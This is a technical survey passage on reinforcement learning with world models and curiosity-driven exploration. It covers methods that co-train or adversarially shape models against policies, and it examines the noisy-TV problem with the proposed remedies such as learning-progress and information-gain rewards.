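When the model trains alongside the policy, half of its data comes from the learned policies, so any error they exploit shows up in the training loss. The bound becomes 2c(π)γδ̄ / (1 − γ)², which no longer contains c(π̂). It still contains c(π), which depends on whether the exploration data covers the states a good policy would visit.

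Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. The helicopter had to hover, and then circle an axis with its nose pointing inwards. The loop learned to hover well with all three sources of exploration data they tried, while the model fitted once did so with only one source in each version of the task. An earlier method, which used the expert only in the first round, improved at first and then levelled off because it explored too little.

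The loop can fail too if no model of the chosen type can fit all the data. More data won't help then, but the problem is detectable because training error is high. Exploration data can also become too small a share of the collection, so that the model is fitted mainly to the states the current policy visits. Ross and Bagnell therefore keep exploration data at half of the collection. Their guarantee covers the best policy from any round, or one chosen at random from all rounds, but not necessarily the last, though the last policy usually did well in their experiments.

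### Which network should move slowly

If the model trains only on the latest data, the policy may never settle. Suppose the robot's model predicts that a tile is safe unless its current data contains a skid there. The robot crosses the wet tile, skids, and switches to the dry route. The next batch contains only dry squares, so the refitted model again predicts that the wet tile is safe, and the robot goes back to it.

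Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse such behaviour as a game. The policy maximises its return in the model, and the model minimises its prediction error on the states that the policy visits in the real environment. Unlike the minimax form of curiosity, this game is not zero-sum, because a lower return for the policy does not in itself improve the model's objective.

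At an equilibrium, neither network can improve by changing alone. The model then predicts the policy's own performance well, but the policy may still be far from the best. This can happen to the robot whose model wrongly predicts a locked door on the dry route. If the model has the right odds for the wet tile, the wet route returns exactly what the model predicts, so training leaves both networks as they are. Rajeswaran and colleagues bound the loss at an equilibrium, and one term in their bound measures the model's error in predicting where the best policy would go. Exploration or a wider range of starting states can remove that term, but more computation doesn't.

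Their remedy for the cycling comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The follower learns fast and the leader slowly, which gives two versions of the loop:

- *Policy as leader.* The model refits thoroughly to recent data from the current policy, and the policy then takes one cautious step.
- *Model as leader.* The policy optimises fully in the current model, and the model then changes only a little, in practice because it trains on all the old data along with the new.

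Rajeswaran and colleagues compared the two leader-follower methods with two simpler schemes on four simulated robot tasks, including one in which a hand with 24 joints turns a pen. When the policy and the world model each responded fully to the other's last version, training made no consistent progress. When both took small steps, training nearly reached full success but needed far more data. Both leader-follower methods improved almost steadily. All the methods used ensembles, so the difference must come from how the updates were organised.

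Which version is better depends on what changes. When the length of a robot arm's forearm changed halfway through training, the version with the policy as leader recovered faster because it soon discarded the outdated data. When the targets changed position instead, the version with the model as leader recovered faster because its model was accurate over a wider area.

### A model trained against the policy

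Offline, the agent can't collect the data that would settle a doubtful prediction. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, let the model settle such doubts against the policy. Their method, RAMBO, first fits a model to the dataset in the usual way. It then alternates between improving the policy and training the model to minimise

λĴ(π) − average log-likelihood of the recorded transitions

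The first term trains the model to lower the policy's predicted return, and the second trains it to fit the data. When λ is small, the second term dominates wherever there is data. Elsewhere, nothing counteracts the first term, so the model increasingly predicts bad outcomes.

RAMBO protects against missing data better than against misleading data. If the robot's record contains no crossings of the wet tile, RAMBO's model can predict a skid every time, and the policy learns to take the dry route without RAMBO having to estimate uncertainty. But if the record contains three safe crossings, predicting a skid makes those crossings less likely under the model, and a small λ won't outweigh that loss of likelihood.

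Rigter and colleagues compute the update by treating the model as a policy that chooses the next state. For each imagined step, they compare the outcome's value with the value expected for that action, and they make worse-than-expected outcomes more probable. The theory covers the set of all models that stay close to the fitted one on the dataset. With high probability this set contains the real environment, so a policy's return in the worst of these models is a lower bound on its real return. The practical algorithm only approximates that worst case.

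On the 12 locomotion datasets of D4RL, RAMBO averaged 68.9, against 64.4 for MOReL. Without the adversarial updates, RAMBO's average fell to 57.9. That comparison favours RAMBO, because its score on each dataset is the best of three settings, one of which has λ = 0. On some datasets λ = 0 scored best, so the adversary did not help there. When Rigter and colleagues instead chose among the three settings using the size and stability of the value estimates, without access to the real environment, RAMBO still averaged 65.5. This partly answers the objection that offline methods depend on online tuning.

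RAMBO did worse on data that included expert behaviour. On the six AntMaze datasets it averaged 11, while the best method without a world model averaged 63.

The method also doesn't correct the model in the ordinary sense. The model's predictions outside the data may become less accurate, but in a direction that the policy has no incentive to exploit. The policy can still reject a plan that is better than the data suggests, like plan C in the earlier example.

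### One objective for both networks

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, make the two networks cooperate. Both maximise the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's real return. For whole trajectories, with p for their real probability, q for their probability under the model and R for their return, the underlying inequality is

log E_p[R] ≥ E_q[log R + log(p/q)]

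where E_p and E_q are averages over real and imagined trajectories. The term log(p/q) charges the policy for imagining things that are more likely in the model than in reality.

The best model for this objective is optimistic by design, raising the probability of each trajectory in proportion to its return. On the wet tile, half the real crossings succeed and return 8.1, and the others return almost nothing, so the optimistic model predicts success nearly every time. An ordinary objective would then value the short route at 8.1. This objective adds a penalty of log(0.5/1), which exactly cancels the advantage the policy would get from the false prediction, because log 8.1 + log 0.5 equals log 4.05, the logarithm of the route's true value.

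Eysenbach and colleagues apply the penalty at each step, which makes the bound looser. Because the real probability p is unknown, they estimate the penalty by training a classifier to tell real transitions from generated ones. If the classifier gives a transition a probability C of being real, then C/(1 − C) estimates p/q. They train the model to produce transitions that the classifier labels as real and that lead to high returns, and they train the policy to avoid transitions that the classifier labels as fake.

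The guarantee holds for any model and any policy, but only if the classifier is perfect. In regions without real data, the classifier has nothing to learn from, so a policy could in principle exploit the classifier's errors instead of the model's. The algorithm tested on harder tasks follows the theory only loosely. It roughly matched earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where exploration is difficult, possibly because an optimistic model encourages the agent to explore.

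RAMBO and *Mismatched No More* thus bias the model in opposite directions. RAMBO's pessimistic bias suits an offline agent, which can't collect new data to correct its mistakes. The optimistic bias of *Mismatched No More* makes more sense for an agent that occasionally returns to the real environment, where it can test the model's predictions.

### A policy trained against the model

Both methods shape the model around the policy that the designer wants to use. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, instead train a separate policy whose only job is to expose the model's errors. The ideal model M̂ solves

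min over M̂ of max over π of |J(π) − Ĵ(π)|

so that even the policy whose return it misjudges most is not far off. Because of the absolute value, this adversary also gains from errors that make a policy look worse than it is, such as the imagined locked door.

Searching all policies for the largest gap would take a great deal of computation. Dann and colleagues replace the search with an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The adversary acts in the real environment, and its reward at each step is the Wasserstein distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the largest gap in return is at most γL times the highest discounted total of this reward, where L limits how fast value can change between states. If value changes by at most 2 per metre, γ is 0.9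 and no policy can accumulate more than half a metre of discounted error, then the model misjudges every policy's return by at most 0.9.

Training then repeats three steps. A critic network learns to distinguish real next states from predicted ones, the model learns to reduce the difference, and the adversary collects new data where the critic still measures a large difference.

The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error in a policy's estimated return, so an adversary can find large prediction errors that barely affect that estimate. For example, it would be rewarded for finding a wall whose colour the model predicts wrongly. Dann and colleagues argue that a good simulator should ignore such details, but acknowledge that a critic of one-step errors focuses less on what matters to policies.

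One test compared models of five simulated systems with 3 to 23 state variables. The starting data mostly avoided situations where small changes have large effects, such as a foot touching the ground. In those situations, the new method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On a pendulum, the average error over all situations rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in the sensitive ones fell from 0.178 to 0.081. However, the standard model had only the starting data, while the new method could collect more, so the test can't separate the benefit of the objective from that of the extra data.

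In a second test, both methods had a million steps in the real environment, which for these tasks was itself a simulator. The standard model learned from data that a reward-seeking policy collected. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each finished model, without any penalty, and ran them in the real environment. The policies trained in the adversary's model came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained in the standard model failed on three. This is good evidence that a reward-seeking policy collects too narrow a range of data to build a model for training new policies. The test doesn't show whether searching for errors works better than other ways of exploring widely.

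Adversarial training can also be unstable. Dann and colleagues prove that the average of the successive models and data distributions approaches an equilibrium, but the proof relies on a convexity condition that neural networks don't meet. On a simulated hopping robot, the outcome depended on how much extra weight the adversary's samples could get. The error in sensitive regions was 0.077 with a limit of 3 and 0.119 with a limit of 10, compared with 0.140 for the standard model. The error also varied more between runs with the higher limit.

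Another kind of adversary takes less compute because it needs no policy. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) makes the small changes to recorded states and actions that most increase the model's error, then trains the model on the altered examples. This smooths the objective that a gradient-based planner optimizes. It addresses errors that are small but change rapidly with the input, like the sine wave in the earlier example, and helps less with errors far from the data.

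### Asking which rollout looks real

When nobody can collect more data, people may still be able to see that a prediction is wrong. RENEW, the method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, shows a judge two imagined transitions and asks which is more physically realistic. If ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the log-likelihoods that the model assigns to them, it takes the probability that the judge prefers the first to be

1 / (1 + e^−(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁))

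Training then adjusts the model to make the transitions the judge preferred more likely. Chatbot developers use the same formula to learn a reward from human preferences, but here it trains the model's dynamics.

The judge has to be asked which imagined behavior is more realistic. If one imagined robot walks around a wall and another passes through it and arrives sooner, a judge asked which did the task better may choose the second, and that choice would reinforce the error the policy is exploiting.

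RENEW collects preference labels where the members of an ensemble disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues started with models trained on 500 transitions from small mazes and gave them 1,600 labels. On 10 by 10 mazes, the share of transitions that the model predicted correctly rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent, compared with 93.2 percent when the labels were spread evenly over the maze. The gap was narrower on 20 by 20 mazes, where RENEW reached 94.9 percent and evenly spread labels reached 93.2. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the model, while evenly spread labels made it worse, probably by overwriting correct predictions.

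Training a world model from scratch on preferences took about a million labels to reach an error comparable to what 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions gave. A label carries at most one bit of information, whereas a recorded transition gives the whole next state. The method therefore makes sense only for repairing an existing model.

In these experiments, a program with access to the true dynamics, rather than a human, supplied the labels by picking whichever transition was closer to the truth. Human judges would make mistakes, and like automatic plausibility checks, they would probably miss false successes such as the fruit in the gripper.

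The main experiments also measured the model's accuracy and uncertainty, but not the performance of a policy trained in the repaired model. As with the wet tile, a single remaining error, such as a false gap in a wall, may be enough for a planner to exploit.

### Robot policies trained in generated video

Researchers mostly tested the methods above on simulated bodies with a few dozen state variables. Robot developers now train much larger policies, called vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Because training on real robots is slow, some developers train these policies in generated video.

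*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects a video world model of about 5 billion parameters while the policy trains. Given the robot's actions, the model generates the next frames, and a small classifier decides whether the task looks complete. That classifier supplies the reward, so a video that wrongly shows success directly reinforces actions that would fail.

WoVR has two safeguards that resemble earlier methods. Some imagined rollouts start from recorded moments shortly before the policy tends to fail, which leaves less time for errors to build up, as with the short rollouts of MBPO. The developers also update the world model once during training, which is the loop of Ross and Bagnell with very few rounds. They train the model on 1,500 recorded attempts by the original policy, improve the policy in generated video, and then refine the model with 1,000 attempts by the improved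 policy.

Jiang and colleagues tested it on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, and on two real robot arms, a Franka Panda and the less precise AgileX Piper. The LIBERO policies started from a single demonstration per task. WMPO, an earlier 2026 method, also trains policies in generated video, but in this comparison it fitted its model once, to 2,500 attempts. The table gives success rates in percent.

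| Training | LIBERO average | Franka | Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 51.1 | 15.5 |
| Reinforcement learning on 2,500 real attempts | 44.6 | – | – |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 64.5 | 18.9 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 80.0 | 28.9 |

The 2,500 attempts were much more useful for training a simulator than for training the policy directly. Each figure for the real arms rests on 90 trials. On the Piper, the three methods succeeded 14, 17 and 26 times, so WMPO's advantage over imitation there could easily be luck. All the WMPO figures come from the WoVR paper, whose team had more reason to tune its own method.

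Updating the world model accounts for only a small part of WoVR's gain over imitation alone. Jiang and colleagues tested this on two of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, where imitation alone averaged 50.0 percent and the full method 82.5 percent. A version whose world model trained on 2,500 attempts by the original policy and was never updated reached 77.5 percent, so with the same amount of data, updating added 5 of the 32.5 points. Starting rollouts near the point of failure added about 3 points. WMPO averaged 66.6 percent on the same tasks, so most of WoVR's lead over it must come from other differences, probably mainly the better video model.

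The update may matter more in longer training or on harder tasks, since the test left out the group with the longest tasks. The training curves do show the problem the update addresses. Before it, success in the generated video kept rising while real success lagged behind, and afterwards the two moved closer together.

RISE, also from 2026, uses a world model to help a robot policy improve itself, but Jiang and colleagues place it among methods that generate synthetic rollouts without using the model as a full simulator for reinforcement learning. They give no scores for RISE, so it can't be ranked against WoVR and WMPO. *WoVR+* (2026) says that World-VLA-Loop also alternates between improving the policy and refining the model, and that most work in this area still treats each source of unreliability separately.

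Even when the world model is updated often, its own scores remain a poor test of the policy trained in it. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, points out that such a policy has been optimised against the same errors that a test would need to detect. For WoVR, only trials outside the generated video could show that real success had fallen behind success in the video.

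## Rewarding prediction error, and the noisy TV

Dann and colleagues' adversary acts in the real environment and is rewarded for the world model's errors. Curiosity-driven learning gives nearly the same reward to the policy that the designer wants to use, but usually for a different purpose. Most curious agents explore to find a task's rewards, and a better predictor is a by-product.

### Tasks with almost no reward

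An agent learns from the rewards it collects, so if it never collects any, it has nothing to learn from. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in a version of Doom with nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent gets a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else, and an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps. The shortest route to the vest takes 270 steps from one of the two hardest starting rooms and 350 from the other.

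Random movement almost never gets that far. In the simplest case, an agent that steps forward or back at random in a straight corridor typically ends up about 46 steps (the square root of 2,100) from its start after 2,100 steps. Its chance of ever getting 270 steps ahead in that time is less than one in 100 million. A designer could add small rewards along the route, but would have to know the route and work out a suitable scheme for every new task.

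Prediction error provides a reward at every step without any such work. It tends to be high where the predictor has had little training data, so it can stand in for novelty. Counting visits would measure novelty more directly, but two camera images are hardly ever identical, so nearly every count would be one. The agent in Doom trains its policy on the sum of a curiosity reward, rᵢ, and a task reward, rₑ. The task reward is zero until the agent finds the vest.

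### The game between policy and predictor

If curiosity is the only reward, one can write the minimax game of Schmidhuber's 1990 scheme, with controller C and model M, as

min over M of max over C of E[Σ γᵗ ‖sₜ₊₁ − M(sₜ, aₜ)‖²]

The sum is the total discounted prediction error along C's path. In practice, both networks improve a little at a time, and neither solves its problem completely before the other changes.

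In the original implementation, as Schmidhuber described it a year later, the model had an extra output that learned to predict the model's own error. The controller learned to produce actions that increased this output, rather than working with the error itself. This let the controller move toward places with high predicted error before the errors occurred.

In a deterministic environment with a capable enough predictor, the value of this game is zero, because the predictor can eventually learn every transition, and then no policy earns any reward from prediction error. All the useful exploration happens before then. The designer therefore relies on the predictor taking long enough to learn that the policy visits many places first.

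To show that generative adversarial networks are a special case of this game, Schmidhuber simplifies the agent's setup in three ways. Each trial lasts a single step. The controller receives no observations and only turns random numbers into an output, such as an image. The environment responds only with a 1 if the image belongs to a given set of real images, or a 0 if it does not. The model predicts this response, which makes it the discriminator, the network that tries to tell real images from generated ones.

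Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.3 chance of being real. The correct answer is 0, so the squared error is 0.09. If the generator changes the image until the discriminator's estimate is 0.8, the error rises to 0.64. Maximising the discriminator's prediction error is therefore the same objective as fooling it. The same argument holds for the logarithmic error these networks normally use. The training data differ, because a discriminator also trains on real images, which the generator does not influence, while a curious agent's predictor learns from the results of the agent's own actions.

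The simplified environment also lacks random outcomes, which cause the most trouble for curious agents. An image either belongs to the set or doesn't, so the generator can't find one whose label changes at random from one trial to the next. When training goes well, the discriminator ends up guessing only because the generated images have come to look like real ones, which is what the designer wanted. A curious agent's predictor may end up guessing merely because the agent has found a random event, such as a coin toss.

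### Predicting features instead of pixels

The formula above doesn't specify what the predictor should forecast. Pathak and colleagues argue against the obvious choice for an agent with a camera, which is to predict every pixel of the next image. Their example is leaves moving in a breeze. No predictor will get the position of every leaf right, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves make no difference to anything it does.

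They sort the causes of change in an image into three groups:

- things the agent controls
- things it doesn't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle with another driver
- things that do neither, such as the leaves

A good reward should depend on the first two but not the third. To get such a reward, Pathak and colleagues predicted *features*, a list of numbers that an encoder φ extracts from the image. In Doom, the encoder reduced four greyscale images of 42 by 42 pixels to 288 numbers.

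The encoder learns which features to keep through a guessing task called *inverse dynamics*. A network receives the features of two successive states and has to guess which action the agent took between them. Moving leaves give no clue to the action, so the encoder gains nothing by representing them. A second network, the forward model, receives the current features and the action and forecasts the next features, φ̂(s′). The intrinsic reward is

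rᵢ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where φ(s′) are the features of the state that really follows and η sets the scale. The same squared distance is the forward model's loss, so this is still the minimax game.

The guessing task also stops the encoder from discarding all the information in an image. If the encoder were trained only to make forecasting easy, it could turn every image into the same 288 numbers. The forecast would then always be right, and the reward would always be zero. Those numbers would be useless for guessing the action.

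The features are less certain to keep the second group. The agent can often work out its own action without looking at the other driver's vehicle, so the encoder may drop the vehicle along with the leaves. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) list this as a possible drawback in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

In Doom the curiosity reward worked well. Starting 270 steps from the vest, an agent without curiosity never learned to reach it, while an agent with curiosity based on learned features learned to reach it in every run. Curiosity based on raw pixels worked about as well. From 350 steps away, only the agent with learned features succeeded, and only in 66 percent of runs, presumably two of the three runs each method had.

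Pathak and colleagues then replaced 40 percent of the image with white noise, which the agent could not influence. When both agents started 270 steps from the goal, the one with learned features still got a perfect score, but the pixel-based one did much worse than before. This is good evidence that the encoder filtered out the noise. The test was fairly mild, though, because the noise was present at every step in every room. It added about the same amount to the reward wherever the agent went, so it could hide the differences between rooms but gave the agent no reason to prefer one.

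The same experiments show what happens when the curiosity reward nearly disappears. With curiosity as its only reward, an agent learned to cross more than 30 percent of the first level of Super Mario Bros., but it couldn't get past a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross. Without further training, the policy covered an average distance of 319 on the third level. After further training there with curiosity as the reward, it covered only 97. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a difficult point and could already predict everything before it, so the reward was close to zero and the policy slowly degenerated.

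### What is left when learning ends

The reward fades like this only if the predictor can learn everything it encounters. In *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, Schmidhuber (2005) concedes that the 1990 scheme "implicitly and optimistically" assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

The assumption fails wherever the outcome is partly random. The loaded die's error split into a part due to chance and a part that learning removes, and the same split holds for any next observation Y. If m is its true average, given the current state and action, and q is the forecast, then

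E[(Y − q)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + (m − q)²

The cross term, 2(m − q)E[Y − m], is zero because Y equals m on average. Only the second term contains q, so the predictor can reduce only that term. Once the predictor has learned all it can, the policy's entire reward comes from randomness, and the policy that encounters the most randomness earns the most reward.

The choice of squared error isn't to blame. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, covers the version in which the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the actual outcome. The expected reward is then

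cross-entropy = entropy of the outcome + KL divergence

where the KL divergence measures how far the forecast probabilities are from the true ones. It falls to zero as the predictor learns, and the entropy remains. For a fair coin, the entropy is one bit per toss.

*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young et al., 2021) further divides the part of the error that looks learnable into *variance* and *bias*. Variance is the error that comes from the particular examples the predictor saw, and it shrinks with more examples. Bias is the error that a predictor of this type would make on average, whatever examples it saw. A curious agent should look for variance, but it can observe only the total of noise, bias and variance.

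They also showed the effect with a predictor alone, without a policy. The predictor was given an image of a handwritten digit and had to predict the next image. A 0 was always followed by the same image again, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. A network trained on squared error learned to copy the zeros, but its error on the ones stayed much higher, so the ones would have kept producing a large intrinsic reward.

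### A room and a coin

Suppose an agent can visit a room or look at a screen. The predictor's squared error in the room is 1 on the first visit and halves with each later visit. The screen shows the result of a fair coin toss as 0 or 1. The best forecast is 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so the squared error is 0.25 every time.

| Visit | Reward in the room | Reward at the screen |
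|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.25 |

The room and the screen give equal rewards on the third visit to the room, and the screen gives more from the fourth visit on. The room's rewards never total more than 2, however often the agent returns, and the screen reaches that total after eight looks. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always takes the higher reward collects about 251, all but 1.75 of it from the screen.

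A new room would still give more reward than the screen at first, but the agent can earn less overall by leaving the screen to reach it. Suppose each step takes as long as one look at the screen, and the new room lies k steps away through familiar corridors, where the reward is practically zero. Going there, visiting the room three times and coming back takes 2k + 3 steps and earns 1.75. Watching the screen would have earned 0.25(2k + 3) in that time, so the trip earns more only if k is less than 2.

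Ten new rooms side by side would justify a walk of almost 20 steps each way. But an agent that has never been there can't learn from experience that the walk is worthwhile until it has made it. The screen therefore hinders exploration most when the new rooms are far away, which is where curiosity was supposed to help.

The problem gets worse when the screen shows many random events at once, as television static does. If the screen shows 100 independent coin flips and the reward is the sum of the prediction errors, each look earns a reward of 25, more than any room in the example.

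### Fifty-four environments with no task reward

Such screens are rare in video games, where curiosity looked very successful in 2018. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 simulated environments with prediction error as the only reward. The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two tasks with simulated robots, a game of Pong in which curious agents controlled both paddles, and two versions of a maze. The team used the game scores only to evaluate the agents.

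The agents didn't even receive a signal when a game ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, a policy that earns 1 for each step it stays alive gets a high score without any curiosity. Without the signal, losing a life is just another transition, but the agents mostly learned to avoid it because it took them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well.

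Burda and colleagues compared several kinds of features. Raw pixels did badly everywhere. Agents using inverse-dynamics features outscored random play in 75 percent of the Atari games. Surprisingly, agents using features from an untrained network with fixed random weights did so in 70 percent. Random features keep more irrelevant detail, but they never change, so the forward model has a stable target.

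With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels. In Pong, its rallies got so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through random background colours.

Random play is easy to beat, however, and the curious agents did worse than random in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity aligns with the score in so many games because of how people design them. Games lead a player from one new thing to the next, and a player who fails sees the same opening again. In Breakout, every brick the ball removes makes the remaining pattern more complicated, so hitting bricks raises both the score and the prediction error. Curiosity may not align with the task's reward in an environment that nobody designed to be interesting.

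A high score doesn't prove that the agent explored, either. In Bank Heist, the player drives a getaway car through a maze of banks and police cars. Leaving the maze and coming back moves the banks to random places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that a curious agent kept going in and out while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, which raised the score. As the score rose, the share of the maze that the car covered fell sharply. Burda and colleagues, who measured score, had not noticed noise causing trouble in their games, but in Bank Heist it reduced exploration while raising the score.

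### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues studied the problem directly by building it into a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. In the maze without a television, an agent with only this reward did not find the goal in any trial. When a curiosity reward was added, the agent typically learned to reach it every time.

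They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features, but when the runs lasted long enough, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently.

The task reward may explain the runs that succeeded. Suppose the designer multiplies the intrinsic reward by 0.01 and sets γ to 0.99. Watching the coin screen forever is worth 0.01 × 0.25 × 100 = 0.25, so a goal worth 1 is the better choice from up to 137 steps away. After enough successes, the policy can learn to walk past the screen. But the agent must first reach the goal without knowing about it, and until then the screen keeps it from exploring. An agent with no task reward would not have this reason to leave the screen.

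### Why control over the noise makes it worse

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) distinguishes noise already present in the environment from noise the agent triggers by its own action. The white noise in Doom is the first kind, and the switchable television is the second.

Inverse-dynamics features can filter out noise that is unrelated to the agent's actions, because it doesn't help the encoder infer which action the agent took. But they preserve the noise from a television that switches to a random channel when the agent presses a button. To infer whether the agent pressed the button, the encoder has to compare the channel before and after, so training encourages the encoder to represent which channel is on. The forward model then has to predict the next channel, which is random.

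Control over the noise also gives the policy something to learn. Noise that is the same everywhere adds equally to the reward for every action, so it doesn't lead training to favour any of them. A button that produces noise makes one action more rewarding than the rest, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding such an action. Burda and colleagues describe an agent in this situation as able to reward itself without making any progress.

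Mavor-Parker and colleagues made the button available everywhere, so the agent didn't have to walk to a screen. In a simple grid of four or six rooms, one otherwise useless action filled about half of the next observation with random values. Without this action, an agent rewarded for squared error visited more different states than one with no curiosity, but adding the action sharply reduced the number it visited. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders, one action replaced the next frame with a photograph from a large collection. This trapped agents with inverse-dynamics curiosity as well as those curious about pixels, although inverse-dynamics features had done better than pixels in both games without the button.

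Real tasks contain many such actions. A robot that drops a handful of gravel, shuffles a pack of cards or stirs a bowl of cereal can't predict the result, and it can repeat the action immediately.

### Errors that only look random

An environment without randomness can have the same effect if the predictor lacks information. Suppose a screen repeats the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1 forever, and the predictor receives only the current number. After either number, the next is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so the best forecast is 0.5 and the reward stays at 0.25, as it does for the coin. A predictor that also receives the previous number can forecast the sequence perfectly. Pathak and colleagues gave their agent the current image and the three before it, which helps with short patterns like this one but not with anything that depends on an event further back or behind a wall.

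A predictor may also be too simple to use the information it has. Suppose a screen shows 1 when exactly one of two lamps is lit and 0 otherwise, and each lamp is on half the time, independently of the other. The best linear formula, which weights the two lamps and adds a constant, forecasts 0.5 every time. The squared error is again 0.25, but it now comes from bias rather than noise, and a small neural network would remove it. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives a harder case, the decimal digits of π. A short program can compute all of them, but a statistical learner that receives only the previous few digits does no better than guessing. If each digit from 0 to 9 is equally common, its squared error averages at least 8.25.

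*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) adds a fourth source of error to missing data, randomness and an unsuitable model. Training may fail to find the best forecast that the network could make. A larger network or better training can reduce some of these errors, but not those caused by true randomness, such as a coin flip. An agent that sees only the size of its error can't distinguish between these sources, so the policy goes where the error is highest, whatever the cause.

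In 1991, Schmidhuber noted that an agent can waste training time by exploring either what its model already predicts well or places where the model is unlikely to improve much further. Rewarding prediction error prevents the first but encourages the second. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes the same fault as an assumption about the *noise floor*, the error that remains after training has converged. Rewarding the raw error assumes that this floor is zero for every transition. The paper defines the floor by what a given network and training procedure can reach, so it includes errors that a better predictor would avoid. By that definition, the screen that repeats 0, 0, 1, 1 has a floor of 0.25 for a predictor that sees one number and zero for one that sees two.

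## Telling learnable from unlearnable surprise

At the coin screen, the predictor's squared error stays at 0.25 however long it trains. A better curiosity reward would fall to zero there but stay positive in a room that the predictor is still learning. Researchers proposed at least six such rewards between 1991 and 2022. The reported scores are now mainly of historical interest, but newer papers still build on these rewards or use them as baselines.

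### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber proposed the first remedy in 1991, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*. It rewards *learning progress*, which is the fall in the predictor's error, instead of the error itself. If e(θ) is the error on a transition when the predictor has weights θ, and one training step changes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the simplest version is

rₜ = e(θₜ) − e(θₜ₊₁)

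In the room, where the error halves with each visit, the reward is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. At the screen, no training can improve on a forecast of 0.5, so the reward should be zero. Kaplan and Oudeyer took up the idea in 2007. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies this tradition to language-model agents and describes the change as a move from "what surprises the agent" to "what the agent is coming to understand".

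Learning progress is hard to measure because each visit gives the agent only one outcome. If the agent uses that outcome both to train the predictor and to check whether the training helped, it can measure progress where there is none. Suppose the predictor starts with a forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin and moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each outcome. If the coin lands on 1, the forecast rises to 0.55 and the squared error on that toss falls from 0.25 to 0.2025. The agent receives a reward of 0.0475, and it would have received the same reward if the coin had landed on 0. But the new forecast is slightly worse for the next toss, with an expected squared error of 0.2525 instead of 0.25.

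For this predictor, one-step progress is 19 percent of the raw error, whatever caused the error. Multiplying every reward by 0.19 doesn't change which policy earns the most, so the agent watches the screen as before. A predictor that takes smaller steps as it gathers data has less of this problem. Another solution is to compare average errors over longer periods, on outcomes the predictor hasn't yet trained on, but the agent then takes longer to notice real progress.

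The choice between error and progress also arises when a designer has many training environments. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) tried two versions of its method, one favouring environments where the world model's estimated error is highest and the other favouring those where the estimate is falling fastest.

### Measuring what the agent learns

Information theory offers a more direct measure. Treat the correct weights θ as unknown, and let H(θ) be the agent's uncertainty about them in bits. The *expected information gain* of an action is the amount by which seeing the next state s′ should reduce that uncertainty:

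IG = H(θ) − E[H(θ | s′)]

Suppose an agent at the coin screen starts by considering every bias of the coin equally likely. The first toss gives it about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After 100 tosses, the next one gives about 0.007 bits, although its outcome is just as hard to predict as the first.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter applied this idea in 2013 to an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and that no real computer could run. VIME, a method from 2016, made the idea practical for neural networks. It tracks an approximate probability distribution over the network's weights and rewards the agent for how far each transition shifts that distribution. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that VIME looks only one step ahead and came without a proof that its reward fades.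 They prove that such rewards go to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment. In their tests, an agent that used such a reward to plan several steps ahead did much better than the alternatives on tasks with sparse rewards.

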